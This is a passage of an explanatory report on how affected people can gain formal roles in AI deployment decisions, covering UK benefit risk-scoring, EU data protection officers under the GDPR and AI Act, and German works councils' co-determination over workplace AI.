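# Formal Representation of Affected People in AI Deployment Decisions

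## What it means to give affected people a formal role

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to score, watch, manage and advise people, most of whom have no part in the decision to use the system. A few institutions could give them a part in it. Employees elect works councils, parliaments appoint ombudspersons, companies name data protection officers, and some American cities have residents' boards that review police technology. Each is a representative role, meaning an office or body whose task includes bringing the interests of affected people into a decision. Affected people are those an AI system acts on or whose lives it changes, whether or not they use it. A deployment decision is a decision to introduce, release, extend, change or withdraw such a system.

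### Who was in the room

In October 2014 Bristol City Council began screening housing benefit claims using risk-based verification. Software sorts each claim by its risk of fraud or error. A low-risk claimant shows little more than proof of identity, while a high-risk one may face a credit check, a visit or demands for more documents. Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022), in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, looked at how British councils came to use the method. The national welfare ministry had recommended it in a 2011 circular and told councils to keep their risk categories out of public view. Some published them anyway. Chichester's policy describes a supplier's model with about 50 variables, in which holding a passport indicated low risk and having a job put a claim in the high-risk group.

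Hintz and colleagues interviewed six senior local authority staff about who had taken part in decisions about the software. Elected councillors made the final decision, sometimes without knowing the details. The idea could come from senior managers, technical staff or a software company that already had a contract with the council. The vendor discussed with the council what evidence the system would use but did not disclose the algorithm. No claimants took part, and no council consulted an outside organisation such as a welfare charity. One council considered asking the public but decided against it. Staff mostly saw the software as a dull back-office tool, though one worried that the public might "overthink it". Six interviews are limited evidence for a claim about a whole country, but the answers about participation hardly differed.

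Nothing here was irregular, since councillors answer to voters and claimants can vote. But a claimant could object only through a local councillor, and first had to know that the software existed.

### Asking people once, or giving them a place

A council could have run a survey, a focus group or a citizens' jury, in which 12 to 25 people hear evidence for several days and then draw conclusions. A citizens' assembly does much the same with 50 to 250 people. A 2019 jury in Manchester considered AI decisions in criminal justice, recruitment and healthcare, and Hintz and colleagues conclude from such events that people without expertise can produce detailed proposals on AI. But the organiser sets the question, and the participants go home afterwards, so nobody is responsible for noticing if the software starts to misjudge claims a year later. Permanent citizens' assemblies would solve this,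 but few exist.

A permanent role exists before a system is proposed and continues after it goes live, so its holder can remember what was promised. However, a temporary jury drawn by lot is usually a better cross-section of the public than a standing board of volunteers, and its members don't serve long enough to grow friendly with officials.

### Five forms of standing

A role's powers depend on its standing, which is a recognised right to take part in a decision. In court, the word has a narrower meaning, the right to sue. Standing in the wider sense comes in five forms, from weakest to strongest.

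*Information* is the right to know that a system exists and what it does. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its algorithmic systems.

*Consultation* is the right to comment before the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that plan high-risk uses of personal data to write an impact assessment, which examines the effects on people. They must also seek the views of those people or their representatives where appropriate. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, point out that a simple survey could be enough under the official guidelines.

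A *complaint* usually comes after the harm, but someone has to deal with it, whereas a consultation response can go unread. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them.

*Inspection* is the right to go and look. Under Sweden's constitution, for example, an ombudsman may sit in on the deliberations of a court or public authority and read its documents (International Ombudsman Institute, *The Instrument of Government (Regeringsformen)*).

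A *veto* is the right to stop the decision. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe has argued for such a veto over algorithms in criminal justice. A veto is one kind of binding power, and the power to force a dispute before an arbiter is another. Any lesser power is advisory, which means the decision-maker may ignore the advice. German works councils have binding power over some workplace technology. Kaminski and Malgieri surveyed data protection and AI laws and knew of none that obliges a company or agency to adopt what affected people recommend.

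Some proposals fall between consultation and veto by requiring companies to explain their choices. This does not block a deployment, but it leaves a record that others can use. A 2022 bill in the US Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have made companies record which recommendations they had rejected, and why. A November 2024 draft of California's privacy rules would have required some businesses that consulted nobody outside to explain why.

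The stronger forms of representation depend on the weaker ones, such as being informed. A board with a veto can do little about software it does not know about, and Britain's benefit claimants were mostly not even informed.

### Where the roles came from

An ombudsperson investigates complaints against authorities. Sweden's parliament set up the office in 1809, after the fall of an autocratic monarchy, to protect citizens' rights independently of the executive. According to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*, the early ombudsmen acted as prosecutors and received only about 8,000 complaints in the first hundred years, and the office gradually shifted towards criticism and advice. Parliament still appoints Sweden's four ombudsmen, and the Riksdag's *The Parliamentary Ombudsmen (JO)* states that their findings are not binding.

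A data protection officer checks an organisation's handling of personal data from the inside. The role developed in West Germany, where the state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970 and a federal act followed in 1977, according to *The BDSG as an important legal basis for the data protection officer*, a page by the professional association BvD. Before the GDPR, only Germany made the role compulsory, according to IAPP's *What will mandatory DPOs look like under the GDPR*.

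Community advisory boards spread because of HIV drug trials. In November 1989, members of the protest group ACT UP came uninvited to a meeting of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the US government's network for testing treatments. According to Campbell and Siskind (2024), *History of CABs and HIV Activism*, an invitation followed in March 1990, and a 22-member community group first attended as observers, then gained a formal place in the network by July. The government institute that paid for the trials later required a board at every site, and by 2011 there were 138 boards, according to *Community Engagement in NIAID's HIV/AIDS Clinical Trials Networks* (2011). At least one local board is older, founded in 1988 according to Washington University's *What is a Community Advisory Board or "CAB"?* HIV trial boards comment on trial plans, consent forms and research priorities. American police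 boards with the same name are also mostly advisory.

Employees elect a works council to deal with management on their behalf. Germany gave works councils a general legal basis in 1920.

An auditor examines an organisation from outside, against a standard. As part of Sweden's constitutional settlement, an act of 1810 provided for parliament to elect auditors to examine the civil service and the central bank. They come close to a modern public-interest auditor, who would answer to the public or to affected people rather than to the organisation. The choice of standard matters as much as the choice of examiner. Accountancy firms audited British councils' risk scoring. One interviewee told Hintz and colleagues that the firms looked first for a written policy that followed the ministry's guidelines, which a council could have even if its system treated claimants badly.

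### Who does the speaking

Kaminski and Malgieri's catalogue compares American and European laws on six points: who counts as a stakeholder, whether the laws provide for collective representation, how consultation happens, whether participants get training and resources, what organisations must record, and whether people have a say over single systems or general policy. The first two matter most for anyone designing a representative role because they determine who speaks, for which there are roughly four options.

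Affected people can speak for themselves. In Washington State and Colorado, a state agency that wants to use facial recognition must take public comments and hold at least three community meetings. Gilman writes in *Democratizing AI* that hearings usually draw better-off people, while those with odd working hours or small children stay away.

Elected delegates have a clearer mandate, but they barely appear in the catalogue. The closest examples are trade unions and Okidegbe's idea of drawing members from a pool, as courts do for juries. In the HIV trials network, the ACTG's *Global Community Advisory Board* has one elected member from the local board at each research site. But elections need a list of voters, and it is not obvious who should be on it when people claim a benefit for only a few months.

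Organisations that represent affected people are easier to find than the people themselves. A 2018 Seattle ordinance gave at least five of the seven seats on a surveillance working group to representatives of equity-focused organisations. Such groups have staff and experience, but they may not have consulted the people they speak for.

The remaining option is expert proxies, who speak for affected people without being chosen by them. The EU's AI Act sets up an advisory forum whose members must have recognised expertise in AI, and some American guidance treats a diverse development team as a partial substitute for outside input. Kaminski and Malgieri note the criticism that relying on diverse teams in this way overburdens employees and expects one person to represent a whole community. Gilman does not consider the advisory councils of large technology companies to be public participation at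 all.

Almost none of the laws define representing a group, so the agency or company often decides what it means. San Francisco organizes its police advisory boards by the city's ten districts, while Phoenix has one board for each of twelve demographic groups. The two methods would select different representatives in the same city.

### Independence, capture and influence

Independence is freedom from the decision-maker. Anyone can assess it by looking up who appoints the holder of a role, who pays them, what they may see without asking permission, whether they may speak publicly, and who can dismiss them. Few roles do well on all five. A company picks and pays its own data protection officer, but it may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, according to gdpr-info.eu's *Data Protection Officer*. Pay is a particular problem for community groups. Kaminski and Malgieri found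 no law that expressly funds these groups' preparation, and they warn that people on a company's payroll, even temporarily, may find it hard to contest its system.

Capture is the process by which a role comes to serve the organisation it is meant to check. Independence depends mostly on rules, but a role with good rules can still be captured, and this shows in its members' conduct over time. Some signs are visible from outside, such as objections becoming rarer although the proposals are no milder, agreeable members replacing critical ones who leave, or members defending the organisation in public. The most useful check is to compare what members have said with what affected people were saying in the same months in complaints, lawsuits or the press. If a board stayed silent while many people complained, it may have been captured.

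Influence is a change in the decision that would not have happened without the role. It is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what the decision-maker would otherwise have done. Bristol stopped using risk-based verification in September 2020. The council said that the software had saved less staff time than expected and had identified very few fraudulent claims, and that Universal Credit, a new national benefit, had sharply reduced the number of new housing claims. Harrow also cited Universal Credit. If a claimants' board had existed in Bristol and had objected the year before, it would probably have claimed credit for the change, despite the other reasons the council gave.

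Even the founding story of the HIV boards has this problem. Treatment Action Group's *HIV Research Advocacy* (2021) credits "Storm the NIH", a 1990 protest at the US National Institutes of Health, with bringing about the first board in a government trials network. But the protest took place in May, and *ACTG Highlights*, a document from the period, dates the network's patient committee to January. The protest probably didn't bring about the board, though activists had been pressing since the previous year and that earlier pressure may well have done so.

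A board's records can understate or overstate its influence. Officials may drop a plan because they expect the board to reject it, which leaves no trace in the minutes. An organisation may also choose advisers who already agree with it, in which case a high acceptance rate is very weak evidence of influence. Cases in which the board or advisers objected are therefore the most informative. Good evidence of influence would be a dated plan, an objection, a changed plan, and a reason from the decision-maker that refers to the objection, with no budget cut or court ruling in the same period that could explain the change.

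### The case for such roles, and the case against

The practical argument is that affected people know things designers need to know. Gilman describes Joe Clark, who lost a food service job in the pandemic and had to upload identity documents to a state website that did not work fully on a smartphone, his only way of getting online. A few people like Clark could have told the designers about the problem before launch. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute behind the HIV trials, came to the same view of the activists who had attacked him. He called letting them in "one of the best administrative decisions I ever made" because they helped design trials that suited patients and still produced good data.

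Another argument for a formal role is fairness. The people harmed by a wrong score are seldom those who save money by using it, and Okidegbe argues that procedures open to everybody do little for groups that start with less political power. Supporters also expect a formal role to make decisions more legitimate, since people tend to accept decisions more readily when they consider the process fair. The evidence for this comes largely from other fields. A 2008 National Academies review of environmental decisions, which Gilman cites, found that public participation is associated with better and more legitimate results on average. This correlation may arise because agencies that are good at consulting the public are also good at making decisions.

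Critics reply that participation takes time and money, a burden that falls hardest on small companies and volunteer groups. They also question whether spokespeople are representative, since the best-funded group may crowd out the most vulnerable one, and a professor from a minority may know little of what its poorer members face. The most damaging charge is that officials who have already decided can hold a consultation just to say they did, which may leave affected people worse off than if nobody had asked. This worry has some support from Julian Clark and Barry Friedman, who studied police advisory boards across the United States and wrote that "in many cases, we came to question the utility" of them.

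These objections conflict. People who fear delay will want roles with short deadlines and few powers, which officials can most easily use as cover. Kaminski and Malgieri favor more power, at least for higher-risk systems, though they accept that it could overload small companies and discourage experiments with more cooperative methods.

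## Data protection officers in the European Union

European organisations that use AI on people often already have a data protection officer, who checks how they handle those people's data. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations had registered one, according to IAPP research cited in the European Data Protection Board's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024). The Board brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. The officer can see plans before launch, but the people whose data the organisation uses have no say in who is appointed.

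### The officer's position on paper

Under Article 37 of the GDPR, a data protection officer must be appointed by public authorities (except courts acting as courts), organisations whose core business involves regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, and those whose core business involves large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records. A retail bank would normally fall under the monitoring rule. Countries can require officers in other cases too. In 2018, German law also required one wherever at least ten people regularly worked on automated processing of personal data. The officer needs expert knowledge of data protection, but may be an outside contractor, have other duties and serve several organisations at once.

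Under Article 38, the organisation must involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data. For an AI system, this ought to mean involving the officer while the plans can still change. The organisation must also provide the resources the officer needs, and it may not instruct the officer on how to do the job or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, so a head of lending should not be able to stop a warning from reaching that level.

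Article 39 lists the officer's minimum tasks: advising the organisation and its staff, monitoring compliance, advising on impact assessments when asked, cooperating with the data protection authority and acting as its contact point. These tasks do not include speaking for the public. However, the organisation must publish the officer's contact details and give them to people when it collects their data, so a refused loan applicant, for example, can write to the officer.

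The officer also has a duty of secrecy, which will usually rule out going to the press when management ignores a warning. The officer can instead go to the data protection authority, which they may consult on any matter.

### A bank's credit model, from plan to launch

Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which loan applicants will repay from their income, past payments and account activity. The head of lending picks a supplier, chooses the data and sets the score below which the bank refuses a loan. The bank should tell its data protection officer about the plan at this stage, but the officer has no vote on it.

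Scoring applicants automatically is a high-risk use of personal data, so Article 35 requires an impact assessment before the bank starts. The bank must write the assessment and ask the officer for advice. The EU guidelines on the role, which the EDPB quotes, recommend that the bank ask whether it has done the assessment correctly, what safeguards it needs and whether it should go ahead. An officer might advise against using records of card payments at pharmacies, because they could reveal an illness.

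Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires the bank to seek the views of affected people, here the applicants, where appropriate. The bank could ask a debt advice charity to comment on the plan or send customers a short survey. It could also decide for itself that consulting anyone would be inappropriate, and the officer could only advise it to reconsider.

Management then decides, and may disregard both the officer's advice and the applicants' views as long as the model is otherwise lawful. The one binding outside check is in Article 36, which requires the bank to consult the data protection authority before using the model if the assessment finds a high risk that the bank's safeguards do not reduce. The authority can order changes. But the bank rates the risk itself, so an optimistic assessment avoids the consultation. The officer is best placed to notice this and can contact the authority.

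After launch, the officer continues to monitor the model, and applicants can write to the officer. The officer could learn more about the model from twenty letters about the same kind of mistaken refusal than from the original assessment.

### The AI Act's second assessment

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, adds an assessment that looks beyond personal data to rights such as non-discrimination. Its Article 27, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 27*, covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harms those groups face. They must also describe the human oversight of the system and what they will do if the harms occur,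 including how people can complain. They then send the results to the national authority that supervises the AI market.

In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a much stronger version. It would have covered almost every organisation using a high-risk system. All of these except small and medium-sized firms would have had to involve representatives of the affected groups, including equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, employers and trade unions, "to best extent possible" and give them six weeks to respond. An organisation that could not produce a detailed plan to reduce the harms would have been barred from using the system.

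The final Article 27 contains neither the duty to consult nor the duty to refrain. It leaves consultation to *Recital 96* in the preamble, under which organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duty alone. The older privacy law is firmer, since Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires consultation, though with a large exception. Article 27 also gives the data protection officer no role in the assessment.

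The officer may still have some indirect influence on the new assessment. A July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets organisations refer to or copy the relevant parts of their data protection assessment. A bank that does this carries over whatever the officer and the applicants contributed to the earlier document. This saves paperwork, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that it could narrow the new assessment to data protection risks. A bank could then overlook the other harms that the new assessment was meant to catch.

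None of this applies yet. The same amendment moved the start date for credit scoring and similar uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that launches its credit model before December 2027 could therefore run it for years without an Article 27 assessment. The GDPR assessment applies in the meantime, and the 2026 regulation does not change the GDPR's rules on data protection officers.

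### Dismissal and conflicts of interest

An employer can get around the ban on dismissing officers for doing their job by giving another reason. German law makes this much harder by allowing dismissal only for a serious cause, whatever the employer's motive. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether a country may set this stricter rule. A German company had ended its officer's employment with ordinary notice. Thomas Helbing explains in *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* that German law required the company to have an officer but the GDPR did not. The court accepted the German rule on condition that it does not undermine the GDPR's aims. For example, a country may not protect an officer from dismissal if the officer lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the work.

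The second case is more revealing about representation. FC, as the court papers call him, had worked for X-FAB, a company in Dresden, since 1993 and chaired its works council. In June 2015, X-FAB and related companies also appointed him their data protection officer. In December 2017, they dismissed him from that post at the request of the data protection authority in the state of Thuringia. FC sued, and two German courts ruled in his favor.

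In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that a data protection officer may have other duties, but not ones that involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data". Otherwise officers would be reviewing their own decisions. National courts must apply this test case by case. Four months later Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2023), ruled that the chair of a works council cannot also be the officer. DLA Piper's *Dismissal of a company data protection officer* explains the reasoning: a works council handles employee data and sometimes decides which data to use and how, and the chair represents the council. The court did not decide whether an ordinary member could do both jobs.

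Some of the affected people had elected FC to his other post, and he lost the job of data protection officer partly because he held that post. The ruling makes sense because it prevents officers from reviewing their own work, but it also separates the person who checks the data from the person whom people elected. Neither case was decided on an objection that the officer had raised to a particular use of data, so they provide little evidence about what happens to officers who object.

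The consequences for employers that break the rules on data protection officers vary. The Norwegian authority fined an employer 4 million kroner (roughly €350,000) over an officer's conflict of interest, closely following the X-FAB reasoning, according to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Some countries do not let their authority fine public bodies. The Dutch authority has mostly treated an officer's poor position as an aggravating factor in cases about other matters. A wrongly dismissed officer may also receive little. Belgian law sets no specific compensation, according to Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO*, which discusses a 2024 Brussels case.

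### What organisations and officers reported in 2023

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated how officers work in practice. Most used a common questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed replies, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers. Organisations therefore gave 86% of the answers to questions about their own conduct, such as whether they follow their officer's advice. The European Data Protection Board acknowledges that organisations may have described the situation more favourably than their officers would have.

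The two groups did answer differently. These are averages of national results:

| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation follows the officer's advice "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation involves the officer every time | 27.9% | 20.8% |

Part of the gap may reflect differences between countries, because most authorities questioned either organisations or officers and only two questioned both. The averages also weight each country equally, though one authority processed 10 replies and another 10,257. Still, the differences are all in the direction we would expect if respondents answered out of self-interest.

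Some answers are more believable because they amount to admissions. In the median country, 14% of respondents said the officer receives instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids. Seventeen percent said the officer takes part in decisions about processing, and 33% said the officer drafts and carries out impact assessments. In those organisations the officer may be checking their own work, which is the problem the court identified in X-FAB. No more than 4.35% of respondents in any country reported dismissal or punishment, but these answers, too, came mostly from employers.

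Officers in the public sector had fewer resources. Where authorities questioned only private organisations, an average of 91% of respondents said the officer had enough resources, compared with 66% where they questioned only public ones. Public-sector officers were also less likely to have a deputy or a budget. This matters for AI systems in welfare, policing or housing, because people usually cannot go to a different public body instead.

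Ten authorities had a broadly positive impression, while four judged awareness and compliance to be low or insufficient. Several believed that officers have a real effect, since organisations reported that they generally follow the officers' advice. But a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of influence. Refusals would be more informative, but in the median country only 35% of organisations said that they always record their reasons for departing from the officer's advice.

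The questionnaire had no question about the kind of processing organisations did, so its results do not separate AI projects from payroll or mailing lists. The closest available measure is officers' role in impact assessments, which risky AI systems should go through. Respondents gave their officer the task of monitoring these assessments less often than any other task. The share was 70% in the median country and 31% in the lowest. An earlier EDPB investigation of cloud services in public bodies found that officers were mostly not closely involved in the assessments. Limited training may also hold officers back, since the EDPB warns that the AI Act and four other new digital laws could by themselves require more study time than many officers get.

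### Assessments with a known ending

An officer's advice matters less if the impact assessment can have only one result. In July 2025 noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, surveyed data protection professionals, mostly officers, managers and consultants. It published the results in *Evidence-Based GDPR Optimisation*. Of those working for organisations that decide how to use data, 82% thought current risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. Respondents also found that impact assessments took a lot of work and gave limited protection.

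The 82% figure warrants caution. noyb recruited respondents through its social media accounts and newsletter, so they were self-selected and probably leaned towards its views. It used 510 of the 1,190 responses, excluding people who had answered less than three quarters of the questions or whose employers were not subject to the GDPR. Most respondents worked for organisations with at least 500 employees. noyb also has a cause to promote. In *GDPR Omnibus* (2026), it uses the survey to argue against a European Commission plan to amend the GDPR, although none of the changes it criticises there concerns the duty to appoint an officer.

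Even so, these respondents had little reason to criticize their own work, and many of them help produce the assessments they described. The true figure could be far below 82% and still be a serious problem for the bank's loan applicants, whose main protection before launch is that assessment.

Respondents also reported very little work on the GDPR's rules for automated decisions. noyb infers that most organisations do not make such decisions, and that the few that make them have streamlined the process. Organisations may instead be making them without involving the officer much, and the survey results fit either explanation.

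### Whether the officer represents anyone

The EDPB describes officers as intermediaries between authorities, individuals and an organisation's business units. This description has some merit, because the GDPR exists to protect people, and an officer who makes a bank obey it helps loan applicants, including those who have never heard of the role. In that sense the officer is a proxy for their legal rights. Applicants would have trouble doing this themselves because they cannot see the model, the data or the supplier's contract.

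But people's interests are wider than their data protection rights, and sometimes the two conflict. A young applicant with no credit history may want the bank to count five years of punctual rent payments. The officer has no duty to ask for this, and might object, because the GDPR favours collecting less data. An applicant may think the bank sets its cut-off score too high, which is a complaint about lending policy rather than data protection. The applicant's partner and children may lose a home because of the refusal, but they are outside the officer's concern if the bank holds no data on them.

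The officer also does not have to find out what applicants want. Applicants cannot elect or replace the officer, who reports to management and does not have to tell them what happened to their letters. An officer can perform every task in Article 39 without ever meeting an applicant, though a conscientious one may well talk to debt advisers and read complaints closely.

Giving officers a mandate from affected people, or power over the design of a system, would conflict with the X-FAB ruling. An officer who helped to decide which data a credit model uses would be determining the methods of processing, and could no longer review them independently. A more modest reform that would fit the role better is to require the officer's written advice to state whether the bank asked applicants for their views and what they said, and to require management to record its reasons if it rejects the advice.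 The officer would still not represent the applicants, but could make it harder for the bank to leave them out unnoticed.

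## Works councils in German companies

Employees in Germany can elect a works council, which can examine new AI systems on their behalf. Unlike a data protection officer, who can only advise, the council can hold up software that monitors staff until it agrees terms with the employer or an arbiter sets them. Most European countries that give employees a legal right to participate limit it to information and consultation (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024, *Human-centered AI through employee participation*).

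### Election, pay and protection

Under the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), employees may elect a council in any establishment with at least five permanent staff. An establishment is, roughly, a unit whose management decides on its staffing and working conditions. Workers aged 16 or over can vote, including agency workers who will stay for more than three months, but senior executives and freelancers cannot. Regular elections take place every four years, most recently in spring 2026. *Betriebsratswahlen 2026* (2025), an employers' guide, describes the election as mainly a matter for employees and the employer's role as passive.

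A works council exists only if employees take the initiative to form one. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* cites research by an employer-friendly institute, according to which only 7% of establishments have one. These establishments are mostly large, so councils still represent about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996.

The employer pays for the council's rooms, equipment, training and necessary experts. Members receive their normal wages while they do council work, but no extra fee. Where there are 200 or more employees, at least one member works for the council full time. The law requires the employer to pay these costs, so it can dispute a particular bill but cannot cut the council's budget after an unwelcome objection.

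Members also have strong job protection. With narrow exceptions, such as the closure of the site, an employer cannot give them ordinary notice during their term or for a year afterwards. To dismiss a member for serious cause, the employer needs the council's consent, or a labour court's if the council refuses. In February 2026 a Munich court found no sufficient cause in one such case (LAG München, *Keine Zustimmung zur außerordentlichen Kündigung eines Betriebsrats*, 2026).

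In return, the council must cooperate with the employer in good faith, keep trade secrets confidential and stay out of industrial action. It cannot call a strike over a new AI system, so it matters a great deal whether it can take the dispute to an arbiter.

### A call-centre tool, from plan to agreement

Suppose a company with 600 call-centre employees wants software that transcribes customer calls, suggests answers and rates how closely each employee follows the script.

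A company must inform its works council about an AI system while it is still planning to introduce it. Section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, which has explicitly mentioned AI since a 2021 reform, also requires the employer to discuss the effects on employees with the council. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, places the duty to inform before the company finalises its decision. Section 80(2) gives the council a separate right to documents throughout the project. The council can enforce both sections in the labour court.

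The EU's AI Act adds a duty for high-risk systems, which include tools that evaluate employees' performance. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using such a system, but does not have to ask for their opinion. The July 2026 amendment that postponed the AI Act's rights assessment also postponed this duty, to 2 December 2027. The law firm Freshfields considers it unclear whether Article 26(7) creates an obligation of its own or only refers to existing rules, and notes that the AI Act leaves national consultation rights intact. A German works council therefore gains little from the article. It matters more to employees who have no council, because they should at least learn that the software exists.

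The council may not understand how the software produces its ratings. A council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, but since 2021 section 80(3) has presumed the need whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays for the expert. Haipeter and colleagues write that the council can hire one without management's permission, which slightly overstates the right, because the two sides still have to agree on the person and the fee. They may also disagree about whether the software is AI at all. According to Freshfields, the Works Constitution Act doesn't define artificial intelligence, although three of its provisions mention it.

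The council's main power comes from section 87(1) no. 6, which covers technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. Courts have long applied it to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* (2021) concludes that it applies to most software. The call-centre tool is clearly covered because it rates individuals. The company must reach an agreement with the council before using the tool. If it uses the tool without one, the council can ask a court to stop it, and employees may not have to follow instructions based on the tool. According to Covington, the council's right also covers systems that were running before the employees had a council.

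If the talks fail, either side can call on a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on a neutral chair or have the labour court appoint one. The chair votes only if the other members tie. On matters such as monitoring, the committee's decision takes the place of an agreement between the two sides. The committee may approve the software on conditions that the council opposed, so the council has no veto. But the council can force the dispute before the committee, and the prospect of months of proceedings gives the employer a reason to compromise beforehand.

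The usual result is a works agreement, a contract between employer and council that applies directly to every employee it covers. In the call centre, the agreement might allow transcripts and suggested answers but permit ratings to be shown only for whole teams. It might also rule out disciplinary action based on ratings and require new talks when the supplier adds a function. An employee who received a warning because of a rating could rely on the agreement in court.

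The council has much less power over job losses than over how the software monitors employees. If the company plans to replace a large part of the call centre with the software, sections 111 and 112 require it to negotiate with the council over whether and how to do so, but the council can force only a social plan, which typically provides severance pay.

### Three limits from the courts

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused a group works council's request for an interim order requiring a company to block ChatGPT and withdraw its guidelines on using it. The company had encouraged staff to use ChatGPT, which they did through a web browser, with private accounts they paid for themselves. The court reasoned that OpenAI might collect data on the employees, but the employer had no access to that data and so could not use it to monitor them. It also treated the guidelines as instructions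 about how to do the work, over which works councils have no co-determination rights.

The ruling was an interim decision by a court of first instance, and it depended on employees using private accounts. Section 87(1) no. 6 would probably have applied if a company licence had let managers see who used the chatbot and when. As a side effect, the ruling lets an employer avoid negotiations by leaving staff to use their own accounts, even though this gives the company less control over confidential data.

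The regional labour court in Hesse set another limit in December 2024, holding that the co-determination right over monitoring technology does not extend to data protection as such. A council may check whether the employer obeys data protection law, but it cannot use co-determination to impose its own data protection rules. The employer remains responsible for data protection. In the call centre, the council could still insist on limits on employee ratings, since these concern monitoring. It would have a weaker case for demanding a particular legal basis for processing the recordings or safeguards for customers.

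The third limit affects people who take most of their instructions from software. Food couriers in cities such as Braunschweig, Kiel and Bremen had elected their own councils, according to heise online's *Federal Labor Court*. Their employer ran some cities as hubs with office staff and others as "remote cities" with only couriers, whom it reached mainly by app or email. In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled in three cases that a remote city is not an establishment that can elect a council.

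The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 28. Januar 2026* (2026) sets out the reasoning in one of the cases. Coordinators in the hub city approved the couriers' holidays, revised their shifts and decided on warnings and dismissals. The councils argued that the law should adapt to digital work and that couriers' shared interests in one place should be enough to define a unit. The judges replied that interests change, which would leave each unit's boundaries uncertain, and that a council needs to negotiate with a manager who has real authority. They said any change to the definition was up to the legislature. They did not decide whether the election was valid, because the lower court had failed to check whether the employee who filed the company's challenge had authority to do so.

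Couriers can still vote under the ruling. Eurofound's *Germany* (2026) explains that they count as part of the central operation or the nearest hub city, and that the ruling avoids splitting representation into units too small to have anyone to bargain with. That concern is reasonable, but an employer that replaces local managers with an app also removes the local council when the app has become what the couriers most need to negotiate about. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* (2025) describes an earlier ruling in the same dispute, in which a regional court accepted that the use of AI is relevant to co-determination but still found that no local council could exist.

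In a statement published in The Left Berlin's *More bad news for Lieferando works councils* (2026), the general works council of the delivery company Lieferando objected to a plan to transfer 2,000 jobs to subcontractors and "bogus self-employed workers". The plan may leave some couriers without a vote, because people whom the law treats as self-employed cannot vote for a works council.

### How often councils are involved

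The best figures on AI come from two telephone surveys by the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research centre in Berlin. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) covers 385 companies surveyed in 2024 and 440 in 2025, with 160 taking part in both years. Interviewers spoke to a manager at every company and to a works council member at 224 companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025. All the companies had a works council and at least 50 employees, and the sample favoured large firms and industries likely to use AI.

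In 2025, 53% of the councils took part in introducing new technology, 44% in monitoring its use and only 35% in planning it. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two worlds of co-determination. In some companies management routinely involves the council, while in others the council has to fight even for its legal rights. The split was about even, and the changes since 2024 were not statistically significant.

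Councils' knowledge of AI improved more than their involvement did:

| Works councils' answers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Management provided enough information to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Members had enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| The council had done nothing to build up AI expertise | 70% | 51% |
| The council had used the 2021 right to an outside expert | 16% | 17% |
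| The council and management disagreed about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |

The number of companies with a works agreement specifically on AI rose from 4 to 31. It also rose from 2 to 12 among the companies surveyed twice, so different samples do not explain the increase. Thirty-one is still a small number, given that 62% of the companies used AI in regular operation. General IT agreements, which also became more common, may cover AI at some of the companies without a specific agreement.

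Where councils were more involved, employees took part more and accepted AI more readily. This correlation does not show that the councils caused the difference, because a considerate management might consult the council, train its staff and choose better software, and get the same results even if the council changed nothing. The survey covered only companies with councils, so it also cannot show what difference having one makes. Some companies gave up AI systems after a pilot, 21 of them in human resources, but Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute this to disappointing results, not to objections from councils.

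### Deutsche Telekom

Haipeter and colleagues studied what a council can achieve in very favourable conditions. They analysed company agreements, interviewed members of Deutsche Telekom's group works council and planned to follow a council committee over two years. Telekom, a former state company, employs more than 90,000 people in Germany, and nearly 80% of its workforce belongs to a union.

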